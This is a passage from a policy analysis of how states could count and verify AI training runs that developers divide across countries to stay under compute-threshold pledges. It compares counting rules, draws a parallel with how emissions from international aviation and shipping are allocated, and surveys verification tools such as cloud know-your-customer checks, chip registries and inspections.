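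Pistillo and Villalobos describe other ways to get more capability from less training. In model expansion, a developer enlarges an already trained model instead of starting again from random weights. They estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute, though the figures come from experiments that were not designed to measure the saving. Any saving above 50% would bring the sample run under the limit in a single country. Developers can also let the finished model do much more computation for each answer, which partly makes up for less training but costs money every time somebody uses the model. Both techniques are loopholes in compute thresholds, as Pistillo and Villalobos say, and they also make it easier to obey the letter of a pledge, so developers have less reason to divide a run.

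Dividing a run is therefore most practical where the developer gains least from it. A run at twice the limit needs three states but offers only a modest improvement. A run at ten times the limit might produce a clearly better model, but it needs eleven states, each with a suitable data center and a government willing to host part of the run. The cases in between are the most worrying. Five states would allow nearly five times the limit, and in a close race between companies, even an eight-month lead might be worth $50 million.

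Moving the whole run to another country could be even cheaper than dividing it. If a state without a pledge has enough chips, a developer can train at one site there and avoid the trouble of dividing the run. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that developers may move their work to countries with weaker rules, and Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, relays a report that both companies have trained models in Singapore and Malaysia to use chips they could not import into China. Open division matters mainly when most of the suitable countries have made pledges. Campaigners for territorial pledges could therefore ignore division at first, but would have to address it successfully as more states joined.

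### Whether another rule would forbid the whole run

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already add together the compute from all the sites. But these laws impose duties on developers, such as evaluating the model or reporting serious incidents, and do not forbid large runs, so the developer of the sample run could comply and still complete it. The avoidance argument's premise that no rule counts the total holds only for prohibitions, because no state has yet forbidden runs by their total compute. If the draft treaty took effect in A, B and C, and its members counted the whole run as its commentary suggests, that premise would no longer hold and the argument would fail, whatever a separate national pledge counted.

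The developer's home state could also act alone. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If the United States banned its companies from taking part in runs above a certain size anywhere in the world, the ban could cover the owners of most of the chips a developer might want to use. The US government has shown little interest in such limits.

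Export controls are another obstacle. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication methods let developers use chips differently but do not reduce the number they need, so control over chip exports still matters. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes a "club approach", in which the United States and its allies would sell advanced chips only to countries that agreed to oversee how developers use them. A state that hosted parts of oversized runs as a business might then lose its chip supply, and it would have few alternatives. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026.

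This gives the exporting countries considerable power, but only if they use it for this purpose. An ordinary export license specifies who may buy chips and where they may go. Once a data center in A has lawfully acquired its chips, the license does not by itself stop the owner from renting them out for 40% of a very large run.

### Chips and power in enough countries

Most AI chips are in very few countries. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centers of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. A sceptic could conclude that a developer would struggle to find three suitable countries, let alone five.

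The available figures do not support this for a run the size of the sample run. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million NVIDIA H100 chips. If about 18% of it is outside the United States and China, that is roughly 3 million chips, though this is approximate because the two figures come from different counts. Allowing for a 10% loss, a third of the sample run takes about 38,000 such chips for 90 days, and the whole run takes 114,000, or less than 4% of those 3 million. Many of these chips are in small clusters or already have customers, but one of the three states could be the United States or China, which together have most of the world's AI compute.

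Electricity is even less of a problem. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design would perform 5×10^28 FLOP in 100 days, so a share of 1.48×10^26 FLOP would need about 30 megawatts at the same efficiency over the same period. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, from a project that forecasts where AI data centers will be built, mentions planned sites of several hundred megawatts in Australia, Malaysia and Japan. Each of these sites could power several such shares at once.

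The pledge itself keeps these demands low. Since no state may host 2×10^26 FLOP or more, no share needs more than about 40 megawatts for 100 days. A larger run requires more countries rather than larger sites, so its feasibility depends on how many countries have a moderately sized data center with modern chips. That number will probably grow as governments and companies build more of them.

Concentrated ownership does not prevent division either. The dozen or so companies that Heim and Pilz consider capable of supplying a frontier run may be easy to watch, but the largest already operate in many countries. *Governing Through the Cloud* gives Microsoft and Amazon as examples. Such a company could divide a run among its own data centers without a partner, and even close monitoring would not stop it if the division were lawful.

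States might respond by setting a much lower limit. This would help with frontier models, since a limit of 2×10^25 FLOP would force the developer of the sample run to find 21 states instead of three. But a low limit is easier to evade by dividing a run that exceeds it only slightly. Rahman, who modeled runs divided among small clusters, found that hardware costs rise much faster than the threshold a developer wants to exceed. A run of 2.4×10^24 FLOP, divided equally among three states with a limit of 10^24, would take only about 200 chips in each for 90 days. Far more companies, universities and governments could afford that than could assemble 38,000 chips in each of three countries.

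## Ways to count and check a divided run

A state can close the gap left by counting only national shares if it compares the whole run with its limit. The hypothetical pledge forbids runs of 2×10^26 FLOP or more, so A, B and C would each have to refuse the sample run of 4×10^26 FLOP, however the developer divided it. The EU already counts a model's cumulative compute, but only to decide which duties apply. States with territorial pledges would also have to decide which of them records the run, whether anyone can combine their records, and how each finds out what happened abroad.

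### Four counting rules

| Rule | Entries for the sample run, in 10^26 FLOP | Result under the limit | Sum of national entries | Incentive | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full charge: every host counts the whole run | A 4, B 4, C 4 | Forbidden in A, B and C | 12 | Keep each run in one country | The run's total |
| Apportionment: a limit on the total, then national shares | A 1.6, B 1.4, C 1.0 | Forbidden, because the total is too high | 4 | Use states with quota to spare | The total and every site's part |
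| Lead state: one state counts the whole run | E 4 | Forbidden by E | 4 | Direct the run from a lenient state | The total and the facts that decide who leads |
| International line: no state counts the run | None; 4 on a separate line | Allowed, unless the line has its own limit | 0 | Add a foreign site to every large run | The total |

Full charge, which counts the whole run against every host country, suits a ban because the developer gains nothing by dividing the run. Each host also only has to know the run's total size, not which country did which part. The double counting does no harm unless the treaty also sets yearly quotas, in which case a small country could use up its whole allowance by hosting 1% of someone else's run.

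Any rule that uses the total has a timing problem. If the three sites work one after another, A finishes its 1.6×10^26 FLOP without reaching the limit. B reaches it after another 0.4×10^26 FLOP, less than a third of the way through its part, and has to stop. B can know this only if the checkpoint arrives with a record of the computation used to produce it. If the developer had to declare its whole plan in advance, A could refuse the run at the start.

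Apportionment avoids the double counting. States first compare the total with the limit, which rules out the sample run, and they record national shares only for runs within the limit. A run of 1.8×10^26 FLOP split in the same proportions would be allowed, and the states would record shares of 0.72×10^26, 0.63×10^26 and 0.45×10^26 FLOP. With yearly quotas, developers would move work to states with room left, but they couldn't train a larger model that way, because the limit on each run's total would still apply. Apportionment needs more information than the other rules, since the states must know what every site did and agree on whether to count repeated or rejected work.

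A treaty could instead name one lead state by a fixed order of tests, for example:

1. the state from which the developer directs the run, if that state has joined the treaty;
2. otherwise, the member with the largest planned share;
3. if two members tie, the one that hosts the coordinator;
4. if neither does, the one whose site starts first.

E would lead the sample run, or A if E had not joined. The treaty should fix the lead before training starts, because otherwise moving a few percentage points of the work from A to B would change the lead halfway through. The larger problem is that a developer can get a lenient lead by choosing where its managers work. E also has no chips to switch off, so A, B and C would have to keep the right to refuse their parts, whatever E decided.

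The international line is the weakest rule if it has no limit of its own. Suppose A alone hosts a run of 4×10^26 FLOP, which the pledge forbids. If the developer moves 1% of the work to B, the run becomes international and no longer counts toward A's total. Even counting national shares would have put A over its limit. The international line would work much better with its own limit and an international body able to enforce it, but that would amount to a limit on the whole run.

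States could combine the rules by comparing the run's total with the limit, using national shares for any tally, and letting a lead state collect the paperwork. This seems the best arrangement, since a lenient lead state could not exempt the run from the limit and the national shares would still add up to the total. If one host refused to join, the others could still act against the developer or keep the model off their markets.

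### An exemption for small shares

A government that hosts a few hundred chips may reasonably ask why it should answer for a whole run. Exempting any state that performs less than 5% of the computation would address this objection, but it would also let a developer avoid the limit by dividing the run among enough states. If the developer divides the sample run equally among 21 states, each performs about 1.9×10^25 FLOP, or 4.76%, so no state counts the run and it goes ahead at twice the limit. With 20 equal parts, each state would perform exactly 5% and would have to count the whole run.

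Finding 21 hosts is much harder than finding the three needed when states count only national shares, so few developers would try this with a run of that size. Each host's share is still about 40 times as large as the entire Covenant-72B run. A fixed percentage also represents more compute in a larger run. For Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, 5% would be 2.5×10^27 FLOP, more than twelve times the amount the pledge forbids.

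Exempting shares below a fixed amount of compute would be safer. With a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the developer would have to split the sample run into more than 4,000 shares to exempt all of it. Better still, the treaty could exempt small hosts from reports and inspections but count their shares in the run's total, which the developer has to declare anyway.

### Fuel for ships and aircraft

Climate negotiators have had a similar problem since 1995. Under the United Nations climate convention, countries report the greenhouse gases they emit, but ships and aircraft on international routes burn much of their fuel outside any country. UNFCCC (1996), a note by the convention's secretariat, describes ships owned in one country, registered in another, managed by a company in a third and crewed through an agency in a fourth. It estimated that international aviation and shipping each produced about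 2% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Only seven countries had reported separate figures for them.

The secretariat set out eight ways to allocate these emissions. Each has a rough equivalent for a training run:

| Option in 1996 | Equivalent for a training run | Main difficulty for ships or aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No allocation | A separate international line | No state is clearly responsible |
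| 2. In proportion to national emissions | In proportion to each state's other AI computing | Ignores who actually flies or ships |
| 3. Country that sells the fuel | State whose grid supplies the power | Operators can fill up elsewhere |
| 4. Country of the carrier, registration or operator | State of the developer or the data center's owner | Companies can move, merge or re-register |
| 5. Country of departure or destination of the vessel | State where the run starts or ends | Complicated for journeys with many stops |
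| 6. Country of departure or destination of passengers or cargo | State that receives the finished model | No system to collect the data |
| 7. Country of the passengers or the cargo's owner | State of the model's users or owner | Even more detailed data |
| 8. Country in whose space the emissions occur | National share | Misses international waters |

Later in 1996 the convention's scientific advisory body kept options 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for further work, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options*. Its sensible criteria for judging them included whether a state could control the emissions it had to count, whether the data would be precise enough, and whether the method covered everything.

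The European Union hoped for agreement on one option by 2005, but its members did not agree. Six of them and the European Commission answered a survey in December 2002. The Commission preferred to allocate aviation emissions by fuel sales and shipping emissions by journeys. Spain, which considered only aviation, put the airline's nationality first. Austria wanted to assign emissions to companies instead of countries, with a cap for each company. The other four gave no ranking.

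Countries kept the option already in use. They calculate these emissions but report them separately from their national totals, as UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport* explains. The reduction commitments that industrialized countries made under the convention and the Kyoto Protocol therefore do not cover them. Under the protocol, those countries had to address these emissions through two United Nations agencies instead, one for aviation and one for shipping. Both agencies were still sending reports to the advisory body in June 2026, 30 years after the secretariat's note.

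The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the shipping agency, has drafted a plan that would set a fuel standard for ships and charge them for emissions above a threshold. Its members approved the draft in April 2025 but adjourned in October without adopting it. In March 2026 the United States asked them to drop the plan entirely, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026).

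On December 4, 2026, the IMO put off adopting its ship decarbonization plan until October 2027, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. Most countries supported the core of the plan, but a handful blocked it, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The meeting produced a compromise text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker than the 2025 measures. Any version would take effect about 16 months after adoption, so ships are unlikely to face the new rules before 2029.

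### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The separate line is the strongest parallel. Governments chose it while they looked for something better, and it left the emissions without a binding limit for decades. A treaty on AI training that put cross-border runs on such a line "for now" could easily end the same way. States that profit from having no limit on the line would also have to agree to one.

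The incentives are also similar. Airlines can carry extra fuel from a country where it is cheap, shipowners can register in a country with mild rules, and developers can move their coordinator or headquarters. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, a British royal commission warned in 2002 that emissions trading would require countries to put aviation back into their national inventories to avoid double counting. Tradable compute quotas would likewise need national shares, even if a separate line were enough for simple reporting.

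But every chip used in a training run, apart from any on future satellites, is on some state's territory rather than the high seas, so the national shares add up to the whole run. Option 8, which the secretariat dismissed as not feasible for ships and aircraft, is therefore the easiest to apply to computing.

The harms from emissions and training runs also differ. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, so a system that leaves out 4% of emissions still covers nearly all of the harm. But a pledge that left out cross-border training runs could miss the largest ones, which are the main runs it is meant to cover.

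A size threshold is also harder to evade in shipping than in AI training. The IMO's draft rules cover ships of more than 5,000 gross tons, which account for over 85% of shipping emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). Owners can buy smaller ships, but they cannot divide a large ship into 21 small ones for a single voyage, the way a developer can divide a training run if it finds the hosts.

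Electricity is a closer match to a divided run than fuel is. The secretariat's 1996 note also considers which country should count the emissions when one country burns coal and sells the power to another. In 1993, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden traded 18 terawatt-hours, 5% of what they generated. If the generating country counts all the emissions, it can use its own fuel data and needs no agreement with the buyer, but the buyer takes no responsibility for the power it uses. If the buyer counts them, both countries have to exchange data and agree on a method, and the UNFCCC lists trades among more than two countries as an open problem.

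A data center in C that works for a developer in E exports computing much as a power station exports electricity. Counting the computing in C is the practical choice for the same reason that electricity is counted where it is generated. The generating country's figure is enough on its own for electricity, but C's figure must be added to those of A and B to tell whether the run is too large.

### What different checks can establish

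That total is only as reliable as the information behind it. States have several ways to check a cross-border run, and they differ greatly in maturity:

| Tool | What it can establish about the sample run | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's declaration | The planned total and each site's part, if the developer is truthful | Usable now |
| Cloud billing records | How many chip-hours one customer used at one provider | Usable now |
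| Customer identification | Who is behind each contract | Near-term |
| Information sharing among providers | Whether several contracts may belong to one run | Proposed |
| Chip registry | How much computing each site could do | Proposed |
| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | Not available on current chips |
| Metering on the chip | How many operations a chip performed | Needs research and development |
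| Inspections | Which chips, records and connections a site has | Established in nuclear arms control |
| Whistleblowers | Sites or plans that the developer left out | Possible without new technology |

(The ratings for billing records, customer identification and metering follow Ansari.)

The developer's declaration comes first, because without it state C would not know what to look for. It should give the run an identifier and list the planned total, every site with its owner and chips, the coordinator's location, and the starting checkpoint. The developer would update it when a site joined or dropped out, and add the actual figures at the end. If A, B and C all received the same document, each could check the part in its own territory and compare results with the others.

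Comparing the sites' declared compute with an estimate from the 6ND rule would reveal some errors. The rule gives about 4×10^26 FLOP for the sample run's model and data, so if the declared sites add up to only 3×10^26, about a quarter of the work is missing. This comparison catches mistakes and careless omissions, but not a developer that also misstates the number of tokens.

Electricity meters provide a rough, independent check. At the efficiency of Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, A's share of the sample run would use about 77 gigawatt-hours. A reading twice as high would need explaining but would not prove a breach, because the site might have older chips or other customers. Ansari points out that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that no published study shows how often such monitoring would raise false alarms.

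### Cloud companies and their customers

Many developers rent their chips from companies that bill by the hour. These providers can use their billing records to work out a customer's accumulated FLOP without seeing its data or code. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require providers to identify large customers, as banks must. For customers near a threshold, providers would record the customer's directors, its real owners and the purpose of the work, and find out whether it was renting the chips to someone else.

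Suppose a different provider runs each site in the sample run and has to report any customer that reaches 2×10^26 FLOP. None of them would report anything. If providers also had to file a warning at half the threshold, the providers for A, B and C would all file one. An authority could then match the three warnings, but only if it knew who really owned each customer, because three subsidiaries with different names might have signed the contracts.

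Seferis and Fist developed a method for detecting divided workloads based on what cloud providers can realistically observe. They tested it against a range of possible adversaries and concluded that detection is likely feasible. Kryś and colleagues, however, think detection will be difficult unless providers share information, and they wrote in 2025 that work on customer identification and monitoring was moving too slowly.

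Much of this disagreement is about cooperation. Ansari reports that software can recognize AI training from power and network data with 95% accuracy in cooperative clouds, but less accurately when developers spread training over several providers. If the run also crosses borders, a provider in country A may not be allowed to send customer data to an authority in country B.

Banking has institutions for this. The Financial Action Task Force, founded by the G7 in 1989, sets common standards and publishes a list of countries that fail to apply them, and the Egmont Group connects 166 national agencies that exchange intelligence. Egan and Heim also note that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers. Compliance now costs financial institutions worldwide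 an estimated $274 billion a year. A compute scheme should be far cheaper, because very few customers need so many chips.

Customer identification has a large gap, however. Google and Meta trained their models in their own data centers, where no separate provider identifies the customer. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies keep the same records about their internal use. Otherwise, the scheme would not cover some of the developers most able to divide a run.

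### Chips, buildings and people

A chip registry would cover both rented and company-owned chips. Owners would report each AI chip when they acquire, transfer or scrap it. State A could use the number and type of chips to calculate the most computation its site could have done in 100 days. It could then reject a declaration that claimed more than that or implausibly little. The registry would not show whether the chips were used for the sample run or for something else.

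It would also depend on owners reporting truthfully where their chips are. Location verification could check these reports by measuring signal delay. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 300 km of the server, because light travels about 600 km in that time and the signal has to go there and back. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. Using several servers can narrow the area, though the method may still not identify the country if the chip is near a border.

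Rahman regards a registry with location verification as one of the best countermeasures, but notes that current chips lack location verification and that owners of many existing chips cannot add it. While those chips stay in use, governments will need other evidence of where they are.

Apportionment requires a trustworthy count of operations at each site, and metering on the chip would come closest to providing one. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the meters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began in 2026, enough chips would not have meters until late 2031 at the earliest. He suggests aiming for meters that reveal tampering, as nuclear safeguards do, instead of meters that nobody can break.

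*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is somewhat more hopeful. It concludes that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware and, with a serious effort, could verify rules on data centers within a few years. One scheme would put special-purpose verification devices into data centers and build another data center that both sides trust, where the parties could check sensitive computations without revealing their secrets to each other. This would suit the sample run well, because its developer will not want inspectors from three countries to copy its weights.

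Even without such devices, inspectors in A could already count the chips, compare the operator's logs with the electricity meters, and look for connections to sites that the declaration omits. They could also examine the first checkpoint to see whether training had begun somewhere else. A's inspectors have no right to enter the site in B, so a treaty would have to provide for joint teams or an exchange of results. According to Rahman, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. Rahman recommends inspections at short notice and, where a run may use several sites, coordinated visits to all of them.

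Whistleblowers can reveal information that no register contains. Every additional site needs people to install and maintain the chips, so a divided run has more potential witnesses than a run in one building. The US program for securities fraud pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. A bill to do the same for illegal chip exports has passed the US Senate. Rahman considers such programs promising against companies but weak against governments, because one state cannot easily reach or protect an employee in another.

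All these tools work best on a few large sites, and Rahman's modeling suggests that many small unregistered sites could weaken monitoring. He proposes combining registries, whistleblower rewards and inspections with ordinary intelligence work, including checking closely who is buying large amounts of equipment. Openly divided runs are easier to check. The developer of the sample run has told A, B and C about every site, so the three governments mainly have to confirm its figures. They could begin with declarations, billing records, meters and visits, all of which exist in 2026.

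### Whether states can govern computing at all

Some sceptics consider the project unrealistic. Computers are everywhere, they are useful for almost everything, and no government can watch them all. Better training methods also keep reducing the computation needed to train a given model. Distributed training makes monitoring harder still. Few states will welcome foreign monitors in their data centers.

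The first part of this objection is wrong about which chips matter. Lennart Heim says in the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* that export controls concern the chips in data centers that train AI, not the simpler ones in rockets or washing machines. A pledge with a threshold of 2×10^26 FLOP would concern even fewer machines, since reaching it takes tens of thousands of specialized chips working for months. Low-communication training lets a developer put those chips in different places, but the developer still has to obtain them.

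The sceptics are largely right about small models, and advocates concede this. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024) argues that control over compute can give governments better information and stronger enforcement, but accepts that small-scale uses probably need other approaches. Egan and Heim's scheme likewise excludes less advanced models, including some that raise concerns about biological or chemical weapons, because a threshold low enough to cover them would burden the industry and overwhelm the government with reports.

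Progress in training methods is the more serious difficulty. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, as Rahman assumes for current conditions, a model that takes 4×10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in a little over three years. States would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover equally capable models, and each reduction would bring in more companies, sites and countries that could host a share. Monitoring is therefore realistic for the largest runs, and for a limited time after a capability first appears.
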